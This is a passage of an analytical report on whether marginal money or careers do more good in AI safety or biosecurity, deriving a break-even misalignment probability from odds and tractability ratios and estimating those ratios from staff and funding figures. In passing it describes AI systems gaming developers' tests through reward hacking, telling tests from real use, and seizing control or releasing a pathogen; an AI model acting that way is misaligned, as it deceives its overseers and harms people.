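# Break-even misalignment probabilities at which biosecurity outranks AI safety work

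## The question and the terms it uses

People who try to reduce existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) tend to worry most about artificial intelligence that pursues goals its makers did not intend and about a pandemic, most likely an engineered one. A donor's dollar or a year of someone's career spent on AI safety research can't also be spent on pandemic prevention.

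Whether an extra dollar or person would do more good in AI safety or in biosecurity, which is work that prevents dangerous outbreaks or limits their harm, depends on how likely each catastrophe is and how much good extra work does in each field. If someone has already estimated the probability of the pandemic and the effect of extra work in each field, the break-even misalignment probability is how likely an AI catastrophe must be for the two choices to be equally good. They should favour AI safety if their own estimate of that likelihood is higher than the break-even figure, and biosecurity if it is lower.

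### What the comparison measures

Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential. An existential catastrophe is what happens when such a threat comes true. Besides extinction, Toby Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, counts a collapse from which civilization never recovers and a dystopia that locks a surviving civilization into a terrible form. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives an example of an existential catastrophe without human extinction, in which an AI system takes control away from humanity and creates a future worth almost nothing, but keeps some people around "as we have done with giant pandas".

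For pandemics, however, the definition can exclude even extremely deadly events. A disease that killed 99% of the world's population would be the worst event in human history, but it would leave some 80 million people alive, and it would count only if neither they nor their descendants rebuilt. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whom Bostrom quotes at length, compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though most people see it the other way round. His reason was that the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years, and only the war that kills everyone would deprive humanity of all that time.

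Bostrom turned this into a rule of thumb called maxipok: maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. This report uses the same measure throughout, the probability that humanity keeps its long-term future. If we counted only the lives of people alive today, a pandemic that killed 99% of them would be nearly as bad as one that killed them all.

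A survival probability doesn't measure how good the surviving futures are. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero but make every later year of civilization 5% less valuable. Under maxipok, this government is the better choice, even though the trade loses more value than it gains. This is a serious objection to using maxipok for every decision. The objection is weaker when both options are ways of preventing catastrophe, but it still applies, because AI safety work might also change how good the surviving futures are.

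### The two risks

An AI system is misaligned when the goals it pursues differ from the ones its makers intended. A minor example is reward hacking, in which a program learns to fool its developers' tests because doing so earns the same reward as doing the work. The worry is that the same fault could occur in a far more capable system that people could no longer correct or switch off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence published in February, describes alignment as "an open scientific problem" and points to experiments in which models can tell a test from real use. It also finds too little evidence to say whether the traits of today's systems would lead to a loss of control. The misalignment probability, a, is the probability that AI systems pursuing unintended goals cause an existential catastrophe.

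An engineered pandemic is one caused by a pathogen that somebody has altered or built, whether its release is accidental or deliberate. One example would be a virus engineered so that people pass it on for weeks before they feel ill. The biological risk, b, is the probability that a pandemic of any origin causes an existential catastrophe, though natural pandemics probably contribute little to it. Bostrom points out that humanity has survived natural threats for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be surprising if one of them wiped out the species in the next hundred. This argument doesn't apply to engineered pathogens, because humanity has no comparable record of surviving them.

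Deaths from a virus made with AI can belong to either a or b. If a terrorist group asks an obedient AI system for help in making the virus, the resulting deaths belong to b, because the system did what its user wanted. If a misaligned system makes and releases the virus in pursuit of its own goals, the deaths belong to a, even though good defences against disease might have stopped it.

Both numbers are degrees of belief that a reasonable person should hold on the evidence available now, not frequencies that anyone could look up. Bostrom illustrates this with a cave that may or may not contain a hungry lion. Walking in is unsafe for somebody who can't tell whether the lion is there, even if the cave turns out to be empty.

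### Why the larger risk can be the worse buy

Nobody can solve either problem completely, so comparing these two numbers isn't enough to decide where effort should go.

Expected value is the probability of a result multiplied by what the result is worth. A project with a 10% chance of solving all of a problem has the same expected value as one that is certain to solve a tenth of it. The career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours scores the two equally in *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, though it concedes that people who dislike risk might rank them differently. Here the long-term future is what has value, so the expected value of a piece of work depends on how much it raises the chance of keeping that future.

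The question is about marginal work, meaning the next unit of money or labour added to what a field already has. That unit can achieve far less than the average unit did. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* gives the example of Malaria Consortium, a charity that first sends treatments where malaria is most common and medicine is scarcest. As it raises more money, it has to move on to places with less malaria, where each dollar saves fewer lives.

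The standard way to put size and marginal effect together is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. According to *ITN framework*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's online reference pages, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at the project that became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the quantitative version in late 2014. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability, in this framework, is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort would solve, and 80,000 Hours asks about a doubling. Neglectedness is a matter of how little effort the problem gets already: the smaller the field, the larger the percentage by which one more person enlarges it. The three multiply:

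(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar) = good done ÷ extra person or dollar

The middle terms cancel, which is why they are defined this way. A problem can do very well on two of the three factors and still be a poor choice. 80,000 Hours notes that ageing accounts for almost two thirds of the world's ill health and that only a handful of institutes study its root causes, but that many scientists think it is extremely hard to do anything about.

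Merging the second and third terms makes it simpler to compare AI safety with biosecurity. From here on, tractability means the fraction of a risk that one unit of marginal work removes. This fraction is f for AI safety and g for biosecurity, and the tractability ratio, R, is g divided by f. If R is 3, an extra million dollars spent on biosecurity removes three times as large a fraction of the biological risk as an extra million dollars spent on AI safety removes of the misalignment risk.

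Some invented numbers show how the smaller risk can come out ahead.

| | Risk X | Risk Y |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 10% | 2% |
| People already working on it | 5,000 | 500 |
| Share of the risk that doubling the field would remove | 5% | 10% |
| Share that one extra person removes (roughly) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Resulting fall in the probability of catastrophe | 1 in a million | 4 in a million |

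Risk X is five times as large as risk Y, but an extra person would remove 20 times as large a share of Y as of X. That person therefore does four times as much good by working on Y.

The second row is hard to fill in practice. *10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (the movement's main discussion site), puts the number of people working full-time on biological existential risk at about 160, and compares this with the 200 or more organizations that work on AI safety. On those figures, hardly anyone seems to work on biosecurity. Yet 80,000 Hours' *Preventing catastrophic pandemics* puts American spending on biodefence at $27 billion in 2026, and cites an estimate of around $130 billion a year worldwide for preventing and mitigating outbreaks of every sort. Both sets of figures can be right, since most of that money doesn't target the very worst pandemics,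 but the comparison needs one definition of biosecurity work throughout. If it counts only the 160 specialists, it also has to allow for the fact that much larger budgets have already paid for some of the easy wins, so doubling the specialists will solve less than it seems.

Averages over a whole field also leave out how well the work suits the person choosing. 80,000 Hours estimates that the best performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. Someone who finds the work demotivating will have almost no impact. A virologist and a machine learning engineer could therefore agree on every number in the table and still be right to choose different fields.

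### How the question arose

That last point was central to an argument on the Effective Altruism Forum in August 2022. *Longtermists Should Work on AI* (simeon_c and Amber Dawn, 2022) addressed people who think that most of what matters morally lies in the far future. Amber Dawn Ace wrote up the ideas of Siméon Campos, who posts as simeon_c. The post argued that advanced AI will probably turn out either extremely good or extremely bad, that no other cause has stakes that large in both directions, and that longtermists therefore have no "AI neutral" scenario to plan around. When a reader asked what proportion of longtermists should work on AI, personal preferences aside, Campos answered at least 95%, and probably nearer 99%. He included people who build the movement or earn money for it, and most of those with a background in biology.

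Much of this rested on a low estimate of biological risk, the post's biggest stated crux. Ord had put extinction from AI at about three times as likely as extinction from disease, and Campos thought he vastly overestimated the disease risk. Campos reasoned that around a thousand survivors might be enough for the species to recover, and that it is very hard for any virus to reduce the population that far. Genetic sequencing that can detect unknown pathogens should soon make stealthy outbreaks harder still. A commenter, Ben Stewart, replied that describing a convincing route to extinction would spread dangerous information, so the lack of published scenarios is weaker evidence of low risk than it looks.

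The most upvoted reply in the thread came from Tom Shlomi, who accepted that AI will decide most of the value of the future but rejected the post's conclusion. Shlomi argued that humanity has to survive long enough to build advanced AI, and that a person very well suited to reducing nuclear risk might well cut existential risk more by doing that than by moving into AI. Gideon Futerman objected more generally that the post had weighed only importance. If AI risk were a hundred times as likely as biological risk but ten thousand times less tractable, it would be the wrong thing to work on.

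Those were toy numbers, and there is good reason to doubt that real ones are so extreme. A few months earlier, Thomas Kwa had argued in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) that if each doubling of resources solves a similar share of a problem, few problems will be more than a hundred times as tractable as others. But Futerman's objection does not depend on a factor of ten thousand. If the two risks are within a factor of five or ten of each other, an ordinary difference in tractability is enough to reverse the answer.

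A short post on the same forum then tried to write the dispute in symbols, with one pair for the probabilities that AI and biological threats cause human extinction before 2100 and another for what a particular individual could do about each. Its rule was roughly that if AI risk is less than ten times the biological risk, people should work wherever they personally can do more. If AI risk is a hundred or a thousand times larger, nearly everyone should work on AI, except those who can do almost nothing there or who are vastly more effective in biosecurity. The post also separated how tractable a problem is in general from how tractable it is for one person. This made it easier to see that the two sides in the thread had partly been arguing about different things, as Campos was mostly discussing the size of the risks and Shlomi was discussing who is good at what.

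The post's notation has a flaw that affects calculations. Its example of personal tractability is the expected reduction in the probability of extinction, which already includes the size of the risk. On that reading, the sizes of the two risks drop out, and the better choice is the work that yields the larger reduction. f and g are therefore fractions of each risk, so that the sizes still matter. Someone who is only slightly more effective in biosecurity should then still choose AI safety when the AI risk is three times larger.

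The post also considered only cases in which AI is the larger risk, sorted them into broad bands, and gave no formula for the point at which the choice flips. It treated each risk as though the other did not exist, which a separate forum post, *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice*, shows is a mistake. In that post's example, AI has a 90% chance of ending the world and a biological catastrophe has a 10% chance, independently of each other. Ignoring asteroids, the example's third risk, humanity has a 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%, chance of surviving both. Reducing the biological risk by one percentage point raises that chance to 9.1%, while reducing the AI risk by one point raises it to 9.9%. The AI reduction raises survival nine times as much because AI would still end the world in most of the cases where biosecurity work prevents a biological catastrophe.

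## How the break-even probability is calculated

The example of a 90% AI risk beside a 10% biological risk used the same method that gives the break-even figure. Humanity keeps its long-term future only if it gets through both dangers. If the two are independent, so that learning about one tells you nothing about the other, the chance of getting through both is a product:

survival = (1 − a) × (1 − b)

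In this product, a is the chance of a misalignment catastrophe if no pandemic causes a catastrophe first, and b is the chance of a biological catastrophe if AI doesn't cause one first.

A unit of AI safety work removes a fraction f of the misalignment risk. The first bracket therefore rises by f × a, while the second stays where it was:

gain from AI safety work = f × a × (1 − b)

A unit of biosecurity work removes a fraction g of the biological risk:

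gain from biosecurity work = g × b × (1 − a)

The factor (1 − a) in the second line is the survival discount, which accounts for the futures that AI would end anyway. AI safety work has a matching discount, (1 − b), which makes little difference when b is only a few percent.

AI safety is the better choice when its gain is larger. Dividing both gains by f, by (1 − a) and by (1 − b), and writing R for g ÷ f, turns that condition into:

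a ÷ (1 − a) > R × b ÷ (1 − b)

A probability divided by its complement is the odds, so 10% is odds of 1 to 9 and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. AI safety wins, then, when the odds of a misalignment catastrophe are more than R times the odds of a biological one. Setting the two sides equal and solving for a gives the break-even probability:

break-even a = R × b ÷ (1 − b + R × b)

Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an engineered pandemic in the next hundred years at about 1 in 30, or odds of 1 to 29. If biosecurity is three times as tractable as AI safety work (R = 3), the break-even odds are 3 to 29, which is a probability of 3 in 32, or 9.4%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of R and for two lower estimates of biological risk.

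| Biological risk (b) | R = 1 | R = 3 | R = 10 | R = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 30 | 3.3% | 9.4% | 25.6% | 50.8% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 2.9% | 9.2% | 23.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% |

Someone who accepts a value of 1 in 30 for b and thinks biosecurity is ten times as tractable should choose AI safety only if they put the probability of misalignment above 25.6%. If b is 1%, the threshold falls to 9.2%.

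Only the first input in the top row is Ord's, and it is rough. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes the warning printed with the figures, that they are meant to show the right order of magnitude. An error of that size in b matters as much as the same error in R, because the formula depends only on R multiplied by the odds of b. A biological risk of 1% with R at 3 therefore gives almost the same result as a risk of 0.1% with R at 30, and both appear in the table as 2.9%. The evidence on R is weaker than the evidence on b. The table also uses the same R for every value of a, although AI safety work may make less progress if misalignment is very likely.

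The calculation also works in reverse. Someone who already has estimates of both risks can divide the odds of a by the odds of b to get the threshold ratio, the value of R above which they should prefer biosecurity. If a is 20% and b is 1 in 30, the threshold ratio is 1/4 divided by 1/29, or 7.25.

### Why odds and not probabilities

Multiplying each risk by the fraction of it that a unit of work removes, and picking the larger number, overstates the break-even probability when R is large. This shortcut puts the break-even at R × b. With b at 1 in 30, it gives 10% when R is 3, close to the correct 9.4%, but 33% when R is 10, where the correct figure is 25.6%. When R is 30 it gives 100%, which means AI safety could never be the better choice. Even a person who was 99% sure of a misalignment catastrophe would have to work on pandemics, although on the same inputs a unit of AI safety work would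 raise the chance of survival about 96 times as much.

The shortcut goes wrong because it counts catastrophes prevented in futures where the other catastrophe still happens. Suppose there are 3,000 equally likely futures, with a at 20% and b at 1 in 30. AI would end 600 of them and a pandemic would end 100, including 20 that would have both catastrophes. AI safety work that removes a tenth of the AI catastrophes prevents 60, but two of those futures also have a fatal pandemic, so it saves 58. Biosecurity work that removes a tenth of the pandemics prevents 10, but AI still ends two of those futures, so it saves 8. Both kinds of work lose two futures to the overlap, which is a fifth of the pandemics prevented but only a thirtieth of the AI catastrophes prevented. The ratio of 58 to 8 is 7.25, the threshold ratio from before, while the ratio of the raw probabilities is only 6.

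When the overall chance of survival is a product, the benefit of raising one factor depends on how much that factor grows in proportion to its current size. Adding one percentage point to a 10% chance of survival makes it a tenth larger, while adding one point to a 90% chance makes it only a ninetieth larger. A unit of AI safety work adds f × a to a factor of 1 − a, so the factor grows by a proportion of f × a ÷ (1 − a), which is f times the odds, a ÷ (1 − a).

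Ord puts the total existential risk over the century at one in six, which includes nuclear war, climate change and threats nobody has thought of yet. If these other risks are independent of both AI and pandemics, they don't change the break-even probability, because they multiply the gains from AI safety and biosecurity work by the same factor.

### When the risks are not independent

In Appendix D of *The Precipice*, on the arithmetic of combined risks, Ord explains that a larger risk matters more than in proportion to its size, and that this effect is stronger the more the risks tend to occur together. In the example of 3,000 futures, if no future were on both lists, AI safety's advantage would be 600 to 100, a factor of 6. Independence raised it to 7.25. If half of the pandemics instead fell in futures that AI would end anyway, there would be 550 futures that only AI would end and 50 that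 only a pandemic would end, a factor of 11. If every pandemic fell in such a future, biosecurity work would save none of them.

When the combined risk is large, success in one field also makes work in the other more valuable, even though the two compete for money. Suppose there are four independent risks of 50% each, which together leave a 6.25% chance of survival. Removing one of them doubles that chance to 12.5%, a gain of 6.25 percentage points. If the other three are already gone, removing the fourth also doubles the chance of survival, but from 50% to 100%, a gain of 50 points. Similarly, if AI safety researchers cut a from 90% to 10%, each unit of biosecurity work would do nine times as much good as before.

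The forum post *Beyond Simple Existential Risk* objects to dividing up the problem this way. It argues that the field, including *The Precipice*, usually treats risks as nearly independent, so that it makes sense to ask which is biggest, and that this habit comes more from analytic philosophy than from empirical science. Risks do share causes. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that war, climate change and poverty could raise existential risk indirectly, by weakening international cooperation and encouraging hasty action. Under those conditions, people might be careless with both laboratories and AI systems.

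A small change to the calculation can meet this objection. Instead of multiplying probabilities, we can compare the chance that only AI ends the future with R times the chance that only a pandemic does. This assumes that each kind of work removes the same share of its catastrophes in every kind of future. With b at 1 in 30 and R at 10, the break-even is 25.6% if the risks are independent and 18.3% if half of the pandemics fall in futures that AI would end anyway. Common causes that make the two catastrophes coincide more often therefore tend to strengthen the case for AI safety when R is above 1. No one knows how strongly the risks are linked, so independence is a reasonable starting assumption until there is a better estimate.

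### Dividing a whole budget

The calculation so far covers one unit of work, but a foundation funding a hundred units also needs to know whether they should all go to the same risk. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) solves this problem for any number of independent risks. In its model, each risk has a baseline chance of survival and an "addressability", the amount by which a given sum of money raises that chance. The paper proves that the first money should go to the risk with the lowest ratio of survival probability to addressability.

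In their illustration, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is worth more than raising the 40% to 80%, although the second increase is eight times as large in percentage points. The first gives humanity a 3.6% chance of surviving both (9% × 40%), and the second gives it a 3.2% chance (4% × 80%).

Spending on a risk improves the chance of surviving it, so its ratio rises. Once that ratio reaches the next-lowest one, the best plan is to fund both risks and keep their ratios equal. Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 20% and 40%, and $100 million spent on either would add 50 percentage points. A donor with $100 million should put the first $40 million into the worse risk, which raises its survival chance to 40%, and then split the remaining $60 million evenly. Both chances end up at 55%, for an overall survival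 chance of about 30.3%. Splitting the money evenly from the start would give 29.3%, putting it all into the worse risk would give 28%, and putting it all into the other risk would give 18%.

Addressability is an absolute change, measured in percentage points of survival, while tractability in the sense of f and g is the fraction of a risk that a unit of work removes. Multiplying that fraction by the size of the risk gives the addressability, which is f × a for the AI risk and g × b for the biological risk. Suppose a is 20%, b is 1 in 30, and a unit of work removes 1% of the AI risk or 3% of the biological risk. Then R is 3, so biosecurity is three times as tractable. But the unit takes 0.2 percentage points off the AI risk and only 0.1 off the biological risk, so biosecurity is half as addressable. Two people can therefore disagree about whether biosecurity is "more tractable" without noticing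 that one of them means fractions and the other means percentage points.

After the conversion, the theorem and the break-even rule agree. The survival-to-addressability ratio is (1 − a) ÷ (f × a) for AI and (1 − b) ÷ (g × b) for pandemics. In the example these come to 400 and about 967, so the first money goes to AI safety, which has the lower ratio. The two become equal when R reaches 7.25, the same threshold ratio as before. It is easy to mistakenly put a ratio of addressabilities into the break-even formula in place of R, which counts the sizes of the two risks twice.

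### Do people get this right unaided?

Elga and colleagues also tested whether ordinary people allocate money this way. In their first experiment, run in November 2023, 783 Americans played the director of an organization that works on existential risk. They divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, knowing how likely each disaster was and how much spending the full sum on it would reduce that likelihood. Each participant worked through six problems drawn from a set of 120.

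Participants spread the money too evenly. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is zero when everything goes to one risk and about 1.10 when three risks get equal shares. The best allocations averaged 0.83, while the participants' allocations averaged 1.03, close to an even split. Participants correctly gave more to the risks that money could reduce most, but they were much worse at giving more to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

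One possible explanation is that people couldn't do the division in their heads. A second experiment in January 2024 tested this with the same 120 problems and 1,289 new participants, for a total of 2,072. One group saw the problems worded as chances of avoiding each disaster instead of chances of suffering it. The other group also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival, which nearly gives the answer. Neither change improved allocations, which on average closely matched those in the first experiment. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, as 59% of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third of the others.

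These results don't establish that foundations make the same mistake, because the participants were members of the public and the model assumes that the last dollar does as much as the first, which Elga and colleagues admit is rarely true. Still, underrating the chance of survival is the same kind of error as using R × b for the break-even. That error would lead a person who puts the probability of misalignment at 50% or more to give too little to AI safety.

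As a remedy, Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall existential risk, rather than the effect of a dollar on each risk. With only two fields, this means calculating how much each budget would raise (1 − a) × (1 − b) and choosing the one that raises it more.

### Whether the product makes any practical difference

When Elga posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo argued in the first substantial comment that the effect hardly matters in practice. An example in the post had three risks of 98%, 91% and 57%, which together leave humanity less than a 0.1% chance of survival. Grilo thought the real chance of avoiding near-term human extinction was close to 100%. If so, the reductions in each risk can be added up, and, ignoring diminishing returns, the money should go wherever it removes the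 most percentage points of risk per dollar.

Elga agreed that the effect is very small when every risk is close to zero, and pointed out that Ord also notes this in the appendix. Grilo then argued that 10% is low enough. When the change in survival is multiplied out, each reduction in one risk is multiplied by the chance of surviving the other, which is between 0.9 and 1 if both risks are at most 10%. The remaining term, the product of the two reductions, is negligible for small sums of money.

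Elga answered with illustrative numbers. If the chances of surviving two risks are 90% and 99%, adding a small amount to the first raises overall survival 10% more than adding the same amount to the second. If the first chance is 80%, it raises overall survival about 24% more. Elga accepted that the difference is modest for risks with a survival chance above 90%.

Multiplying a ratio of probabilities by (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a) converts it to a ratio of odds. With b at 1 in 30, this correction increases AI safety's advantage by 7% when a is 10%, by 21% when a is 20%, and by 93% when a is 50%. When a is 90%, it multiplies the advantage by nearly ten.

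So Grilo is right if the condition holds. Nobody knows R to within 7%, so a person who puts misalignment at 5% can multiply R by b and stop there. But the condition is a claim about a, the number people disagree about most. Grilo was also talking about human extinction, while a includes catastrophes that leave people alive but without control of their future, so a should be somewhat higher than the chance of extinction from AI. The product matters a great deal for people who think a misalignment catastrophe is fairly likely.

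### Why the value of the future usually cancels

The break-even probability does not depend on how good the long-term future would be. If a surviving future is worth V, the gain from AI safety work is f × a × (1 − b) × V, and the gain from biosecurity work is g × b × (1 − a) × V. V cancels when the two gains are set equal, so two people could disagree about it by a factor of a trillion and still share a break-even probability. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that high existential risk lowers the value of surviving this century, since later centuries may be just as dangerous. If he is right, V is lower for both fields, which may be a reason to fund poverty relief instead of either but does not change which of the two is better.

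V cancels only if the futures that AI safety work saves are as valuable, on average, as the ones that biosecurity saves. Otherwise, R must be multiplied by the average value of a future saved from a pandemic and divided by the average value of a future saved from misalignment.

There is a decent argument that a future saved from misalignment is worth more than one saved from a pandemic. A civilization whose advanced AI systems do what their makers intended could use them to guard against later dangers, including pandemics, whereas one that has escaped a pandemic may face another a decade later. If this makes a future saved from misalignment worth twice as much, an R of 10 has the same effect as an R of 5, and the break-even probability at a biological risk of 1 in 30 falls from 25.6% to 14.7%.

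But biosecurity may also make the future safer. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* points out that if other existential risks were lower, humanity could more safely delay building superintelligent AI while researchers worked on alignment. Biosecurity would make waiting more attractive by reducing the chance of an engineered plague in each extra year. If this doubled the value of a future saved from a pandemic, R would double to 20 and the break-even probability would rise to 40.8%. I doubt that either factor is as large as two, though nobody has measured them.

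The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Total existential risk* reports two further caveats from Ord. First, the catastrophes may not be equally bad. A permanent collapse of civilization might be somewhat better or worse than extinction, but this difference is small compared with the loss of everything humanity could have achieved. Second, some risks are more likely to arise in worlds with high potential. AI is the obvious example, because it could greatly improve the future as well as destroy it. That would make futures saved from misalignment more valuable than average. The effect shrinks, however, if almost every long future eventually includes advanced AI, because a world saved from a pandemic would then have much the same potential.

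The calculation so far divides futures into saved and lost. *Beyond Existential Risk* rejects that division, on the grounds that the values, institutions and distribution of power that take hold this century could last for an astronomically long time even without an existential catastrophe. Any influence that AI safety work has on them would add a separate term to its side of the comparison, and the size of that term cannot be worked out from a, b and R.

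## How much more tractable biosecurity might be

If biological risk is 1 in 30, raising R from 1 to 30 raises the break-even probability from 3.3% to 50.8%, so the answer depends heavily on R. Nobody can measure R directly, because that would require observing a fall in the probability of something that has never happened. But a first estimate can be made from the number of dollars and researchers each field already has, along with an assumption about diminishing returns.

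### Why the smaller field has an advantage

The usual assumption is that returns are logarithmic, meaning each doubling of a field's resources removes a similar fraction of its risk. If growing from 100 researchers to 200 removes 5% of a risk, growing from 200 to 400 removes about another 5%, even though the second step requires adding twice as many people.

Let F be the fraction that a doubling removes in AI safety, and G the fraction that a doubling removes in biosecurity. One extra person enlarges a field of 100 by 1%, which is about a seventieth of a doubling. The same person enlarges a field of 1,000 by a tenth as much. What an extra person achieves is therefore proportional to F or G divided by the size of the field, and dividing g by f gives:

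R = (G ÷ F) × (resources in AI safety ÷ resources in biosecurity)

If a doubling achieves the same in both fields, R is just the number of times larger AI safety is.

Cotton-Barratt, who worked out the quantitative version of the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework, also gave a theoretical argument for logarithmic returns. In this argument, a field is a collection of separate problems, some of which take a week to solve and others a thousand years. Cotton-Barratt assumes that about as many problems take 1 to 10 weeks as take 10 to 100, and that harder problems are worth no more than easy ones. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each tenfold range of difficulty takes about ten times as much work as the one before and yields about the same benefit. Each doubling of total work therefore adds about the same benefit.

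Cotton-Barratt also found roughly logarithmic returns when researchers start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the work they take. Returns follow this pattern less closely if researchers work on all the problems at once. In a model with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last, doubling the work from 1,000 units to 2,000 cut the value of the next unit by a factor of only 1.4, compared with the factor of 2 expected under logarithmic returns.

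The rule can also fail when a field is just starting or nearly finished, or when one discovery is worth far more than the rest. Alignment might depend on a single insight, and the specialist part of biosecurity is so small that it may still be just starting. A commenter on Kwa's post about tractability illustrated the problem with very small budgets by noting that, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doubling spending from $1 million to $2 million would have done almost nothing to get a vaccine to billions of people, while doubling it from $100 billion to $200 billion would have done a great deal. The commenter thought you should assume logarithmic returns when you know little about a problem, and drop the assumption once you know more.

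### What current staff and budgets imply

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, 600 on technical research and 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work. The count covers organizations that focus on AI safety or contribute significantly to it. A commenter thought it missed dozens of other such organizations, so the true number is probably higher.

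The figure of 160 people working on biological existential risk, from the forum post on ten big biosecurity projects, uses a stricter definition. It leaves out people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job and people whose work helps but isn't aimed at the worst pandemics. By these two counts, AI safety has 6.9 times as many people. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), said in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that fewer than 100 people worked full-time on strategies that cover the worst cases. That would make the ratio at least 11.

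The AI safety count is also a year old. The field grew from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year. Another year at that pace would bring it to about 1,500, more than nine times the 160 biosecurity specialists.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main grantmakers in AI safety. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, but that money is for catastrophic risks generally, which may include biosecurity. The next largest item, an estimated $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, also covers some biological work. The total counts some grants twice, because funders give to one another, and leaves out AI companies' spending on their own safety research.

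Coefficient Giving expects to grant more than $100 million for biosecurity in 2026. Other donors also fund biosecurity, but apparently add proportionally less than they do for AI. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, gave 86% of its $34 million to AI and 7% to biosecurity, a ratio of about 12 to 1.

In the table, G equals F, so R is the ratio of resources. The last column gives the break-even probability when biological risk is 1 in 30.

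| What the ratio compares | AI safety | Biosecurity | R | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, 160 specialists | 1,100 | 160 | 6.9 | 19.2% |
| Full-time staff, worst cases only | 1,100 | under 100 | over 11 | over 27.5% |
| Largest funder's grants, 2026 | $900 million | $100 million | 9 | 23.7% |
| All listed AI funders against the largest biosecurity funder, 2026 | $1.75 billion | $100 million | 17.5 | 37.6% |
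| All listed AI funders against all biosecurity spending, adjusted for quality | $1.85 billion | $1 billion | 1.9 | 6.0% |

The third and fourth rows assume that Coefficient Giving's $100 million for biosecurity comes out of its $1 billion. The fourth probably overstates R, since it counts many AI donors but only one biosecurity donor.

The last row uses an older 80,000 Hours profile, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, which puts biosecurity spending at billions of dollars a year. Because that money is poorly allocated, the profile gives a guess that it is worth about $1 billion of well-targeted spending. On that figure, biosecurity is hardly neglected compared with AI safety. Christian Ruhl, who leads work on global catastrophic risks at the donor organization Founders Pledge, argues instead that governments mostly neglect the most extreme pandemics, so private donors have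 to fill the gap.

The right figure depends on what a new donor would buy. Drug companies and governments have spent heavily on vaccines, so an extra million dollars there probably achieves little, and the low R is closer to the truth. Hardly anyone has stockpiled durable respirators. Snyder-Beattie knew of an order from the US Department of Defense but no other large buyer, so a donor who wants to pay for respirators should use the narrow count and the higher R.

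These ratios can change quickly. Expected AI safety grants more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, and if biosecurity funding had stayed flat, R for donors would have risen by the same factor. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, warns of a coming "funding shock" and cites an estimate that $37 billion to $100 billion a year could become available for philanthropy of all kinds. A few percent of that would at least double the AI safety field's budget. The same donors might also fund biosecurity, though. In November 2026 the training organization BlueDot Impact listed ten projects it wanted people to start with its seed grants, all of them in biosecurity.

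### How different G and F could be

Besides the ratio of resources, the formula depends on G ÷ F, and Kwa's argument about tractability puts rough limits on that. Suppose that doubling the resources behind a typical problem gives a 10% chance of solving it. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same 10% chance. Kwa thinks few solvable problems are that intractable. A problem ten times more tractable than typical would be solved by a single doubling, and such problems are rare. Most problems therefore fall between a 1% and a 100% chance per doubling, a hundredfold range.

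If doubling AI safety work removed 1% of misalignment risk, doubling a group of 160 people would have to eliminate biological risk for G ÷ F to reach 100. Someone who thinks R is in the hundreds needs something close to that for biosecurity to outrank AI safety work.

Kwa allows for exceptions. Returns can be linear, as with paying for rubbish removal when each load costs the same. Stockpiling masks seems to work the same way, at least until everyone has one. A problem can also be impossible, or nobody may know how to approach it, as with teleportation. One commenter applied that last case to AI, noting that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organizations, saw no promising approach to the core of the alignment problem. If that is right, F could be far below 1%.

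Other comments bear on R. One noted that a field may be neglected because something prevents progress. The commenter had looked for somewhere to donate for adaptation to extreme heat and found no organization that could take the money. A similar shortage in biosecurity would make donations less valuable and people who can found organizations more valuable. Another commenter argued that long effort without success is evidence that a problem is hard, which counts against AI safety more than against a plan that few people have tried. A third reported that Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, had said almost every intervention he looked into was as likely to do harm as good. If that were true of some piece of work, and the harms were as large as the benefits, its f would be zero and no finite R would describe the comparison.

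### Cotra's advice to change fields

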